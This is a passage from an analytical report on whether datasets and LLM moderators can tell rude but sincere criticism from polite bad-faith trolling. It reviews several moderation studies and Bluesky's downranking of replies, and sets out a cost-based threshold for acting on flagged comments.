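None of the datasets in the table fully crosses tone (rude or polite) with good or bad faith in argument. Ziegenbein and colleagues' corpus comes nearest, since readers can use its labels to find serious arguments with toxic emotions. However, its labels for seriousness and openness cover only part of good faith, and the raters never saw how the writers behaved afterwards. Herrmann and colleagues fully crossed two labels for memes, but the labels were tone and intolerance. Researchers have begun to label good and bad faith directly, for instance in a 2026 set of replies.

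The best example of a dataset that labels heat and trolling separately is the collection of 182,707 threads of public conversation with the chatbot Grok that Migliarini and colleagues released. Google's Gemini model rated how heated the discussions were from 0 to 3, with insults and repeated aggression at the top. In a separate step, it judged whether a thread contained trolling and, if so, which type, such as sealioning or derailment. In principle, a researcher could use these labels to find heated threads without trolling and calm threads with it.

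The labels are less useful than they sound because the instructions for trolling contradict each other. Under the opening instructions, people in a heated argument are not trolling if they care about the topic, and persistent questions are fine if they are sincere. But under the decision rules that follow, the model should answer yes if the conversation contains sarcasm. A model that followed these rules would label many angry but sincere critics as trolls.

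The labels also describe whole threads, so they don't identify which person was trolling. Migliarini and colleagues report no human check of the labels. Every thread involves Grok, so some of the trolling is people teasing a chatbot, which doesn't waste anyone else's time.

### What the missing dataset would need

A dataset that filled the gap would have to include whole threads, so that raters could see what came before a comment and, ideally, how the writer responded to replies. Researchers could ask each rater to judge a comment twice, first after reading the thread up to that comment and again after reading the rest. The difference between the two judgements would show how much a site gains by waiting before it acts.

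Raters would also need the writer's earlier posts, to see whether comment 4 is a first question or one of many like it. That history should include posts that moderators removed, marked with the reason for removal. Without them the dataset would lack the rudest comments, as the *Globe and Mail* datasets do.

Several people should rate each comment, and the dataset should keep each rater's answers. Raters should say separately whether the comment is rude, whether it has substance and whether the writer seems to be in good faith, with "can't tell" as a possible answer to the last question. Kern and colleagues (2023), cited by Herrmann and colleagues, found that raters agree most when they judge tone and content at the same time. If half of the raters can't tell whether a comment is in good faith, a site should not let software decide.

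Even unanimous raters could be wrong about a stranger's motives. Researchers could add some threads in which they had asked volunteers to argue sincerely or to waste people's time politely. They would then know who was sincere, though volunteers pretending to troll may behave differently from real trolls.

The dataset also needs pairs of texts that differ only in tone, like comments 1 and 2. Suppose raters see the same thread and history, and 10% suspect bad faith behind comment 1 but 40% behind comment 2. Since only the tone differs, the 30-point gap is the effect of rudeness on judgements of motive. Polite and rude versions of comment 4 would show whether courtesy makes raters less likely to suspect a time-waster. A language model could write the second version of each text, but people would have to check that it kept the point, since the rewrites that Habibi and colleagues tested sometimes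 lost it.

Polite trolling may be rare, so a random sample could contain too few cases to learn from. Researchers would have to search for cases deliberately, and then publish how common they are in ordinary threads. Otherwise a site could misread the scores, as many users misread Perspective's.

The dataset would not have to be huge. The models that Herrmann and colleagues trained on their memes stopped improving well before they had used all 2,030. At the $13 an hour that Ziegenbein and colleagues paid their raters, having five people each spend five minutes on each of 2,000 comments would cost about $11,000. Threads take more reading than memes, and the models might need more of them, but labelling would still be affordable.

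The comments are harder to get. Only the sites have complete posting histories and the comments their moderators removed, and publishing either could expose the people who wrote them. Migliarini and colleagues replaced users' names with codes and released only the tweets' ID numbers, so researchers have to download the tweets again. They can't recover the text of tweets that the writers or the platform have deleted, and trolls' posts are among the most likely to be deleted.

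## How well LLM moderators tell harsh criticism from abuse

An LLM moderator can start work without a labelled dataset because the site tells it in plain language what to forbid. In principle, a site could write a rule that catches abuse but spares rude dissent, and revise it the same day if it didn't work. Researchers have begun to test whether models can follow such a rule. Much of this work uses Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, because anyone can download its posts and its moderators' decisions.

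### How a written policy becomes a prompt

One label that Bluesky's moderators attach to posts is "rude", defined as "Rude or impolite, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose." The last three words distinguish it from Perspective's idea of toxicity. A crude post with a constructive purpose is not "rude". Comment 2 on the traffic study should therefore not get the label, because it asks for a new count in October.

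The simplest way to use the definition in a prompt is to paste it in. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, told each model it was a social media moderator, gave it the definition and one post, and asked for "yes" or "no".

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues wrote a much longer prompt. It had up to three parts: the definitions of the labels (242 words), the principles behind the policy (1,574 words) and detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts (1,198 words). By the same count, Meta's policy has more than 26,000 words. The model had to return at most one label and rate its own confidence from 1 to 5, in a fixed, machine-readable format.

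The detailed rules exempt harsh posts from the "rude" label if they contain substantive criticism, disagreement or debate "without an intent to attack". They also exempt crude language aimed at a situation, object or experience instead of a person or group. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers wrote these exemptions themselves, partly from phrases in Bluesky's transparency report.

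The wording doesn't settle how to treat Comment 2. "Garbage" and "damn" are aimed at a study and a traffic count, so the second exemption covers them. "What idiot counts cars in July?" is aimed at a person, and the first exemption covers it only if the writer did not intend to attack. The model therefore has to guess the writer's motive from a single comment, which the exemption was supposed to avoid.

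None of Bluesky's labels for individual posts fits comment 4, the polite time-waster. The nearest rule, in Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025), applies to accounts. Bluesky may restrict people who make a high number or proportion of their posts mainly to anger, provoke or belittle "instead of to contribute criticism or a genuine opinion". That is close to a definition of bad faith, but a moderator can apply it only after looking at many posts by the same person. The guidelines also forbid posting repeatedly in ways that disrupt normal conversation, which might cover the third appearance of comment 4 but not the first.

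According to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview*, automated systems handle spam networks and coordinated attacks, while trained moderators decide whatever needs context or nuance. Researchers who ask a model whether a post is rude are therefore testing it on work that Bluesky has chosen not to automate.

### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues tested their prompts on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts from 2025, some with images. A quarter were random, a quarter had labels from Bluesky, a quarter were unlabelled but closely resembled the labelled ones, and the rest came from verified organisations such as news outlets and government agencies. Two of the researchers judged every post separately, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third settled their disagreements, most of which concerned rude, intolerant or threatening posts.

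The table shows results on the random posts, which are closest to what a site would see every day. The models had the full policy in their prompts.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

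Bluesky's moderators had no false positives on these posts but missed most of the violations, probably because they mainly review posts that users report, and most posts go unreported. The models found far more violations, but the share of their flags that fell on acceptable posts ranged from 45% for Gemini to 69% for GPT.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle rudeness, because six of the nine labels concern nudity, sexual images, gore or self-harm. The scores also depend on about 27 posts, since the researchers found violations in only 2.7% of the random posts. With the full policy, no model in the table flagged anything from the verified organisations, but this is only partly reassuring because news outlets and ministries rarely insult anyone.

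Models given only the label definitions flagged far more posts than people did. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, which is the most useful result for a site that wants to protect rude dissent. The principles alone helped less, and two models flagged slightly more posts when given them. Detailed rules probably work better because they specify what to leave alone, but most of them concern images, so the drop in flagged posts may owe little to the exemptions for harsh criticism. The full policy slowed Gemma 4 only modestly, from 61 to about 49 posts per minute, each with text and an image.

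A site can also show the model earlier decisions instead of rules. Majumdar and colleagues gave the models ten past examples for each label, along with the short definitions but without the exemptions. When the examples were typical of their label, the best models did about as well as with the full policy. When the examples were instead the past cases most similar to the post under review, the models' false positives roughly doubled, to 28.7% of the harmless random posts on average. False "rude" labels rose from 523 to 1,247 across the ten models. An angry critic's post will use vocabulary similar to an abuser's, but that similarity does not necessarily make it rude.

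Gemma 4 made the same mistake with typical examples. It flagged 27 posts that it had passed with the full rules, but the human labels supported passing 22 of them. The wrongly flagged posts included "Performative horseshit" and "You're going to hell".

Models built for safety checks did worse than general ones. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to spot unsafe exchanges with chatbots, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts under its own policy and 0.24 under Bluesky's. Llama 4 Scout, a related general model, scored 0.44. Llama Guard often failed to flag targeted insults that the policy in its prompt covered. A site that wrote a careful exemption for rude dissent could not count on such a model to apply it.

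### Why models split on "rude" and "safe"

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label. When they disagreed about whether a post broke the policy at all, Gemma 4 had often labeled it rude and Qwen 3.5 had labeled it safe. Majumdar and colleagues asked both models to explain their decisions and quote the rules they relied on. In these disagreements, Gemma 4 tended to quote the definition of "rude", and Qwen 3.5 tended to quote the exemptions.

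One post called a politician, apparently Donald Trump, a "low life sob" and "useless". Gemma 4 labelled it rude, citing personal attacks without constructive substance. Qwen 3.5 allowed it as harsh political criticism of a public figure. The lines the researchers print contain insults but no reasons, so Gemma 4's label fits the exemption for substantive criticism better. Qwen 3.5 seems to have treated any insult to a politician as criticism. If a model doesn't check for substance, the exemption protects abuse as well as dissent.

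Gemma 4's explanation is also flawed because it applies the ban on "extreme or repeated personal attacks" in Bluesky's guidelines to a single post. The guidelines use that phrase for accounts that make many such attacks.

These explanations may not be the real causes of the verdicts. The researchers asked for them after each model had decided, and a model can find a fitting quotation for a decision it reached on other grounds. The models did disagree, though, and when two of the researchers reviewed the cases that one model labeled "rude" and the other "safe", they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them. A site that switched from one model to the other would remove different angry posts under the same policy, with no agreed answer on which model was right.

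Models in general have trouble with exceptions to rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between people and chatbots, with policies of about 20 rules each, and asked them to list exactly the rules each conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used an invented vocabulary. Listing exactly the broken rules is much harder than giving one verdict on one post, so a site should not expect these error rates on comments. But the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is relevant, because a rule that spares rude dissent is an exception.

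### A test without replies

Chou and colleagues' short prompt did well on their own test. The test used 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude" and 786 random unlabelled posts, and two of the researchers judged all of them by the same definition. The seven models agreed with Bluesky's labels on 84% to 91% of the posts. Bluesky and the two researchers agreed with one another on 83% to 92%, so the models' agreement fell within the human range.

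To keep the data uniform, Chou and colleagues excluded replies, posts that mention another user and posts with links from their test, but most dissent is a reply to someone. People who swear in replies are more often swearing at a person than people who swear in opening posts, who are often complaining about their day. A moderator also has to read the earlier post to see whether a reply has a point. Random posts are also mostly easy to classify. A fairer test of the exemption for constructive purpose would compare rude posts that make a point with rude posts that don't.

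Chou and colleagues contradict themselves about the models' errors. In the abstract, they write that the models were better at passing acceptable posts than at catching rude ones, but in the results they report the opposite. On posts where Bluesky and both researchers agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts and correctly passed 91% to 96% of the others. The results are probably right, since they include figures. If so, the models are more likely to flag an acceptable post as rude than to miss a rude one, and that is the error that affects rude dissenters.

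Some of the "yes" answers came from a content filter run by the company hosting GPT-5, not from the models. The filter blocked 136 posts in the rudeness test, and the researchers counted each one as "rude".

Even with a false-alarm rate of 4%, wrong flags could far outnumber correct ones, because Bluesky applies the label very rarely. Of the 4.3 million English text posts that Chou and colleagues collected, Bluesky had labelled 26 as rude. If nearly all the rest were acceptable, the model with the lowest false-alarm rate would still wrongly flag about 170,000 of them. Bluesky's moderators have surely missed some rude posts, so a few of the model's flags on unlabelled posts would be correct, but they would be hard to find among so many wrong ones.

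### Surface wording and intent

A single verdict can't show which feature of a post the model responded to. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tried to find out by asking about one feature at a time. They gave four models texts from four datasets and, in separate prompts, three criteria:

- **Appearance** covers strongly offensive wording. A mild, joking or quoted bad word doesn't count unless it is severe, repeated or dominant.
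- **Intention** covers writers who themselves take a harmful stance. Criticism, quotation and neutral reporting don't count.
- **Demonstration** covers text that gives usable detail on how to do harm.

No dataset had labels for these criteria, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score every text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive wording, harmful subject matter, approval of harm and neutrality. They call this method DECO. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. A text counts as harmful in intention only if it scores above 3 for harmful subject matter, above 3 for approval, and more than 2 points higher for approval than for neutrality. For example, a comment that scores 8 for subject matter, 5 for approval and 4 for neutrality is not labeled harmful in intention, because its approval score is only 1 point higher than its neutrality score.

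On 20,000 news comments from Civil Comments, the models flagged offensive wording too often and harmful intention too rarely. They caught 83% to 94% of the comments with strongly offensive wording, but they also flagged many mild, joking or quoted words, so only 57% to 63% of their answers on this criterion were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a quarter of the comments that the formula marked as harmful in intention, and GPT-5.2 caught a third. Both were still right about intention more than 90% of the time, because few comments had a harmful intention and a model can score well by passing nearly every comment.

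The pattern varies by setting and model. In conversations with chatbots, three of the four models wrongly flagged harmful intentions more often than they missed real ones. The two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, caught more of the harmful intentions in the news comments than GPT-5.2 and Gemini did, but they were wrong more often overall.

The study can't establish the models' absolute error rates because its answer key comes mostly from another model. Five people checked 200 of the texts, and their majority view matched the key's derived labels 82% of the time on appearance and 84% on intention. Pairs of them agreed only about 70% of the time on either criterion. Some of the models' "errors" must therefore be mistakes in the key or cases on which people would disagree, though these could hardly explain why GPT-5.2 missed two thirds of the harmful intentions.

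In this study, "intention" is also narrower than bad faith because the formula requires a harmful subject, such as violence or hate. Comment 4 on the traffic study has no such subject, so DECO would mark it safe even if its writer openly planned to waste other people's time. The results show that models react more readily to wording than to motive, but they don't show how models would treat a polite troll.

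### Asking a model about good faith

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether a reply is in good faith. *In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on replies to Twitter/X posts from American news outlets and government agencies. Two people coded 400 replies, and a third broke ties. The researchers dropped three replies that were not in English, then gave ChatGPT-4 each of the other 397 with the original post and a list of signs of good and bad faith, and asked for a one-word answer.

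The two coders agreed on 87.7% of the replies (kappa 0.64), and ChatGPT agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% (kappa 0.75). The raw agreement is almost the same, although the kappas make the model look clearly more reliable than a person. ChatGPT also had an easier comparison, because the third coder had already removed some of the individual coders' mistakes from the final labels.

The codebook is a bigger problem. Its signs of bad faith include a "sarcastic / dismissive / aggressive" tone, personal attacks, generalisations and a lack of depth. Its signs of good faith include a respectful tone and relevance to the topic. By these criteria, comment 2 shows bad faith because it is aggressive and insults someone, while comment 4 shows good faith because it is polite, on topic and phrased as a question. A model could match this codebook perfectly by judging only tone, so the study can't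 show whether a model can tell a rude critic from a polite troll.

The coders considered more than tone. They accepted a reply to NBC News that said a former party official "belongs in jail", and a sarcastic reply to the National Park Service about people who take selfies with bison. But no one reported how often the coders judged rude replies to be in good faith, which is the figure that matters here.

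Chen and colleagues give different figures for the share of replies from verified accounts that are in bad faith. The figure in the abstract is 91.7%, which has no visible source. The figure in the body is 81.3%, based on ChatGPT's labels for all 31,283 replies, and the human-coded sample implies 78.1%. The body still supports the conclusion that verified accounts behaved worse than others, since ChatGPT labeled 71.5% of the replies from unverified accounts as bad faith.

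Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the codebook were perfect. The error rates would still make the model unsuitable for removing comments. ChatGPT wrongly called 23 of the 126 good-faith replies bad, or 18.3%, and it caught 252 of the 271 bad-faith ones, or 93.0%. In this sample 68% of the replies were in bad faith, so most flags were right. An ordinary comment section should have far fewer. If 5% of 10,000 comments were in bad faith and the error rates stayed the same, the result would be:

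| | Bad faith | Good faith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 465 | 1,734 | 2,199 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 7,766 | 7,801 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 21% of the flagged comments would be in bad faith. For half of the flags to be correct, the model's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 18% to about 5%. That may be possible with a newer model, since ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, or in a calm thread, where good faith is easier to recognise than under a news outlet's most contested posts. A site would have to measure the rate on its own comments, which would require reliable labels for good faith.

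### The same word from different speakers

Slurs are the clearest case in which the words alone don't settle whether a text is abusive. Members of a group often reclaim a slur used against them, and among themselves it can express pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how eight systems handle reclaimed slurs. Four were general LLMs, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four were built for moderation, including Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation service. Perspective served as the older baseline.

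The test used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, against Black people, gay men and women. At least five members of the relevant community judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory, and the majority view was used as the label. Agreement between the systems and the community was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. It was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the one against Black people, where nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post.

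When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's service came closer to the community's judgements, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. The explanations changed to match the definitions whether or not the verdicts improved. Models that had mentioned playfulness or personal experience now wrote about "pride" and "camaraderie", because those words were in the prompt. An explanation that repeats the policy is therefore poor evidence that the model has applied it.

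The F1 score of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers told it that reclaimed language was allowed. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts too, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Most of the gain came from flagging less of everything, which is similar to the effect of raising a threshold. A site that adds "allow harsh criticism" to its prompt should check whether the model also passes more abuse.

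The test was partly unfair to the models. The community members judged each post on the assumption that its writer belonged to the group, but only the longer prompt mentioned this. If a model given the basic prompt treated the writer as a stranger, its judgments weren't comparable to theirs. The sample is also small, and WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots. Still, a real moderator usually doesn't know who the writer is either, and the text rarely shows it. Rude dissent poses the same problem, because the words "you idiot" alone don't show whether they were written to an old friend in a forum or to a newcomer.

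### Separate questions

One way to stop tone from deciding everything is to ask about tone, substance and conduct separately. The four comments on the traffic study would then get different sets of answers:

| | Does it insult anyone? | Does it make a point or ask a real question? | Has the writer ignored earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Comment 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
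| Comment 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Comment 4 | No | It appears to | Yes, twice |

The site can then write an ordinary rule that combines the answers, for instance one that removes insults without substance and sends repeated questions to a person for review. It can revise the rule without changing the prompts, and it can tell a writer which answer counted against them.

Researchers have only partly tested whether LLM moderators can tell harsh criticism from abuse. The DECO study asked models to judge comments by one criterion at a time, and its comparison of appearance with intention comes closest to separating tone from motive. On news comments where these two criteria called for different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right 74% of the time, Gemini 72%, Llama 66% and Qwen 42%, so the stronger models can answer the two questions differently. On comments where both answers should have been the same,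 however, the models got both right only 39% to 52% of the time, mostly because they judged wording offensive when the answer key did not.

None of these studies had a model judge substance as a separate question. Tone might affect that judgment too, since GPT-4 tended to favour politeness when Shahid and colleagues asked it which comments were constructive. Conduct is the least tested of the three. Migliarini and colleagues had a model label heat and trolling in separate steps, but they didn't check its labels against human ones.

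### Adding the thread

*"You" Is Not Toxic* tested a small version of showing a model the thread by comparing labels for replies with and without the comment they answered. It calculated how many times likelier a reply was to be labelled toxic when the comment above it was toxic. Seeing that comment raised this ratio for human raters, from 2.48 to 3.36, but lowered it for the models. It fell from 1.46 to 1.24 for Anthropic's Haiku, from 1.70 to 0.98 for Qwen and from 1.67 to 1.28 for Gemma.

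According to *"You" Is Not Toxic*, models rate a toxic reply as less toxic when it appears next to a toxic comment. That might help a critic who swears back at someone who insulted them first, but it would also help two trolls who insult each other. It also means that a model's judgments of rudeness shift with context in a way that people's do not. The test covered only one earlier comment and toxicity labels. It did not examine whether a whole thread helps a model recognise polite bad faith, although comment 4 can be recognised only that way.

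A comment's topic or speaker can also mislead a model. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) took 5,000 harmless news comments and added a short introduction to each, naming the topic of the discussion or the speaker. Models wrongly flagged more comments when the introduction mentioned politics than when it mentioned the workplace, and more for Republicans than for Democrats. The study used a single template and only a few topics, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

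A site should also keep unrelated comments out of the prompt. Sending a model many comments in one request can save money, but the verdict on each then depends partly on the others. In *Judged in Company* (2026), grouping Chinese comments into batches of 16 by topic instead of in their original order changed 6.7% of the decisions on one dataset and 8.7% on another, slightly more than rewording the instructions did (5.8% and 7.1%). For borderline comments, the average verdict from six different batches still differed from the model's verdict on the comment alone in 10% to 24% of cases. Rude dissent is likely to be borderline, so batching puts its writers most at risk.

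### Comparing a comment with a polite version

Pairs of texts that differ only in tone, such as comments 1 and 2, can test both a site's moderator and human raters. The site submits each version to the model in a separate request. If the model flags only comment 2 as written in bad faith, tone has decided the answer, but if it flags only comment 2 as insulting someone, it is correct. The test works only if the site asks these two questions separately, because a change in a single "violation" verdict could be either correct or a mistake.

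None of these studies compared an LLM moderator's verdicts on rude comments with its verdicts on polite versions of the same comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* came close by changing "you" to the third person, but it kept the tone the same. Habibi and colleagues used their polite rewrites to measure how much content the rewriting lost. Some of those rewrites lost the writer's point, so a site would have to check that its own rewrites kept the point before comparing verdicts.

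One changed verdict is weak evidence, since the batching experiments suggest that rewording the instructions alone can change 6% or 7% of decisions. A site would need a few hundred rude comments paired with politer versions, and a comparison group of polite comments reworded without changing their tone. Suppose the bad-faith verdict changes for 8% of the polite comments and 30% of the rude ones. The 22-point difference is roughly how much rudeness affects the model's judgement of motive. The site would still learn nothing about comment 4, which is already polite and so has no politer version.

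## What platforms do with a flagged comment

How much a wrong verdict harms a critic depends on what the site does next. The table lists six possible actions. For each, it compares the effect on a real troll with what the writer of comment 2 on the traffic study would lose if a moderator mistook her for a troll.

| Action | Cost to the wrongly flagged critic | Effect on a real troll |
|---|---|---|
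| Removal | Nobody reads her point about the school holidays, and the deletion stays on her record | The comment disappears, but the troll can post another |
| Hiding the comment from everyone except its writer | Nobody reads her point, and she can't appeal because she doesn't know | The troll gets no replies and may give up |
| Downranking | Fewer people read her, and those who do may expect abuse | Fewer people take the bait |
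| A prompt before posting | A short delay, and perhaps a milder comment | Almost none, because the troll can ignore it |
| An offered rewrite | She may accept a version that loses her point | Free help with sounding polite |
| Human review before publication | Her comment may appear after the discussion has moved on | A delay, and a reviewer who reads the thread may notice repeated questions |

Secretly hiding comments works well against trolls because they don't notice it and so don't open new accounts. But when a platform hides a critic's comments by mistake, the critic doesn't notice either, so this is the hardest mistake for a critic to put right.

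### A threshold for acting

Whether a site should act depends on how sure it is and on which mistake costs more. Let p be the probability that a comment's writer is in bad faith. If the site acts, it silences a critic with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_false. If it does nothing, it misses a troll with probability p, at a cost of C_miss. Acting is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

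which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If silencing a critic is four times as harmful as missing a troll, the threshold for the probability of bad faith is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it is 0.5. This 0.8 is unrelated to the common cut-off for Perspective scores, which measure toxicity rather than the probability of bad faith.

The probabilities below are invented, like the comments, but they show how much the answer depends on what the moderator has read.

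| | Probability of bad faith, judged from the comment alone | Judged with the thread and the writer's history | Act at a threshold of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| Comment 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | No |
| Comment 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Only after reading the thread |
| Comment 4 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Only after reading the thread |

Based on the comments alone, the site should leave all four up. A site that bans insults can still remove comment 3 without guessing at anyone's motives, but the ban would also cover comment 2.

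Under this rule, a model's flags can justify action in one place but not in another. In Chen and colleagues' sample, where most replies were in bad faith, about 92% of ChatGPT-4's flags were right, which is enough to justify action. In an ordinary comment section, only about a fifth would be right, which is too few even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Sites can usually downrank a comment instead of deleting it or leaving it alone. Suppose that removal harms a critic by 4 units and prevents 1 unit of harm by a troll, while downranking harms a critic by 1 unit and prevents 0.8. If p is the probability that the commenter is a troll, downranking does more good than harm when p is above 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.56. Removal is better than downranking only when p is above about 0.94, so a site that can downrank should keep removal for the clearest cases. It would downrank comment 3 before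 reading the thread, and downrank rather than remove comments 3 and 4 after reading it.

Just above the lower threshold of 0.56, more than four in ten downranked writers are sincere, so a site that downranks freely will wrongly penalize more critics than one that only deletes, though it will harm each one less.

The harm also varies from comment to comment. The discussion loses little when comment 2 disappears if somebody has already made the point about July politely, but otherwise it loses the best objection to the study.

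### People who do not come back

A rejected critic may also leave for good, a loss that counts of flagged comments don't include. The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia, where the number of active editors had been falling for years. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) traced the decline to newcomers who stopped editing soon after they started, including some who had made useful contributions in good faith.

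Wikipedia's editors responded to its rapid growth with stricter quality control and with software that let them undo a suspect edit within seconds. Halfaker and colleagues concluded that both were key causes of the loss of new editors. The tools caught vandals, but they also made it easy to reject a clumsy beginner without explaining why.

The evidence comes mostly from comparing editors over time, so other changes on Wikipedia may have contributed. Editing an encyclopedia also takes more commitment than commenting on a bus lane, and a rejected commenter may simply try again. Still, C_false should include everything a person would have written later had they stayed, which could be a lot for a newcomer with expertise. Those who stay may also behave worse, as Cheng and colleagues found among users who had lost many early posts.

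### Asking the writer to think again

A prompt before posting avoids most of these problems because the writer makes the final decision. Twitter tried one that appeared when its software detected potentially harmful or offensive language. Katsaros and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw the prompt deleted 9% of the tweets, revised 22%, and presumably posted the remaining two thirds or so unchanged. The prompted tweets also drew fewer toxic replies.

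In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) looked for what could go wrong with such prompts. They held four workshops with a total of 18 design researchers, experts on online hate, volunteer moderators, and people who regretted sending something toxic. The participants designed an imaginary phone keyboard that would react to toxic messages as someone typed them.

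From the discussions, the researchers described a range of people who might see a prompt:

- people who don't realise that their words hurt
- people who lash out when upset
- people who are abusive for fun
- people who perform for an audience
- determined and organised abusers

Participants expected prompts to help the first of these groups most and the last hardly at all. A prompt therefore mainly changes how sincere people behave. This suits a site that wants less rudeness but does little against bad faith, and the writer of comment 4 would never see a prompt.

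Workshop participants also raised concerns about mistaken prompts. They worried most about the injustice of these warnings, especially to communities whose ordinary speech the software misreads. Warner and colleagues add that people may gradually change how they write to avoid prompts. A prompt can also make a critic look worse, because anyone who posts after a warning seems to have meant every word. If a site recorded ignored warnings and treated them as evidence of bad faith, it would repeat the mistake of counting the engineer's deleted posts against her.

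Trolls could enjoy the warnings. One moderator predicted contests over "who can be the most hateful with a percentage score". Warner and colleagues suggest a notice without a number, and perhaps a vaguer word such as "inappropriate". That would leave trolls no score to compete over, but it would also give an honest writer less idea of what to change.

All of this comes from people imagining a product, so it identifies risks without showing how common they are. Twitter's figures come from real use but don't separate angry critics from abusers.

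Some sites could go further and offer the writer a finished rewrite. For comment 2, it might read "The schools are shut in July, so please repeat the count in October", which keeps the whole argument. Other rewrites would lose part of it. When Habibi and colleagues had a model soften tweets, the new versions sometimes left out the accusation. Writers can reject a bad rewrite if the site doesn't impose it, but someone in a hurry may click "accept" without noticing what is missing.

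### Bluesky's downranked replies

Bluesky has begun to use a milder measure for replies than labelling or removing them. Bluesky (2026) reports that in October 2025 it began testing software that looks for replies that are toxic, spammy, off-topic or made in bad faith, and makes them less visible. Readers have to click once more to see such a reply, unless they follow its writer. The company kept the replies accessible "in case we get it wrong".

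A flag for toxicity is likely to be more reliable than one for bad faith, because bad faith rarely shows in a single reply. Both flags have the same consequence, though, so comments 2 and 4 could both end up hidden until a reader clicks to see them.

The exception for accounts that a reader follows softens the effect on friends who tease each other, one of the groups that toxicity classifiers misjudge. It helps critics less. If the retired traffic engineer replies to the city's account, her followers, who already know her views, will see the reply in its usual place. The officials and most of their audience don't follow her and will have to click to see it, so she will lose many of the readers she wanted to reach.

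Bluesky says that daily reports of anti-social behaviour fell by about 79% after it introduced the detection, and treats the drop as proof that people now see much less toxicity. It is probably right, because people can't report what they don't see. But reports would fall just as much if many of the downranked replies were rude dissent, because readers often report critics who annoy them. To find out how many sincere people downranking affects, Bluesky would need to have people read a sample of the downranked replies in their threads and publish the share that made a point.

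Other changes may explain part of the drop. Late in 2025 Bluesky was replacing its six broad reporting options with 39 specific ones, and it had to map the old category of anti-social behaviour onto the new harassment category. Reports of all kinds per thousand monthly users also fell by 50.9% over the year, partly because Bluesky had cleared a backlog and hired more staff to deal with bots and spam. Comparing users with and without the new feature over the same weeks would separate its effect from those of the other changes.

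Much of what users report as harassment is ordinary rudeness. Bluesky received 1.99 million harassment reports in 2025 and put 1.86 million of them in a residual category. That category includes reports from the old system and, according to Bluesky, much behaviour that is unkind but within the rules. Users filed only about 29,500 reports under trolling, an option that did not exist for most of the year.

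Bluesky users can make lists of accounts, and some have given their lists abusive names. When someone reports a list, software checks its title and description and, if they are overtly toxic, hides the list from everyone but its maker. The maker can change the wording and appeal, and Bluesky then restores the list. Moderators used to take toxic lists down, which frustrated people who lost their work. A similar arrangement would suit comment 2, since the writer could drop "idiot" and have her comment restored.

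In November 2025 Bluesky also introduced strikes. Minor violations bring warnings and short suspensions, and repeated ones can add up to a permanent ban. This is fairer than banning someone for a single lapse, but a sincere critic who is rude every week could still collect enough strikes to be banned.

### Is it paternalistic?

Some users objected to Bluesky's plans for replies because the company would be deciding for them what they should see. Bluesky's Paul Frazee wrote that the criticism of the measures as "paternalistic" resonated with him most.

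He answers that Bluesky had tried leaving the decisions to users. It gave them blocks, shared blocklists and volunteer-run labelling services, and people still complained about their replies. Many never found the tools because there were too many. Others knew about them but didn't want to use them, since deleting a post or closing replies can look like admitting defeat. Labelling services also affect only the people who subscribe to them. He thinks the best tool so far has been the setting that lets only followers reply, but he considers making it the default more aggressive than downranking.

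This is a reasonable defence of a default, especially as readers can undo it with a click. But it covers only readers, and a mistake harms the person who wrote the reply, who has no setting to change.

Frazee also describes an idea for a "personal moderator", a labelling service that users would appoint to moderate replies to their own posts. Its decisions would apply to everyone reading those replies. This would remove the objection that the company decides for the user. But if a city posted an announcement of its bus lane, the city would be choosing who moderates its critics.

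### Reviewers disagree too

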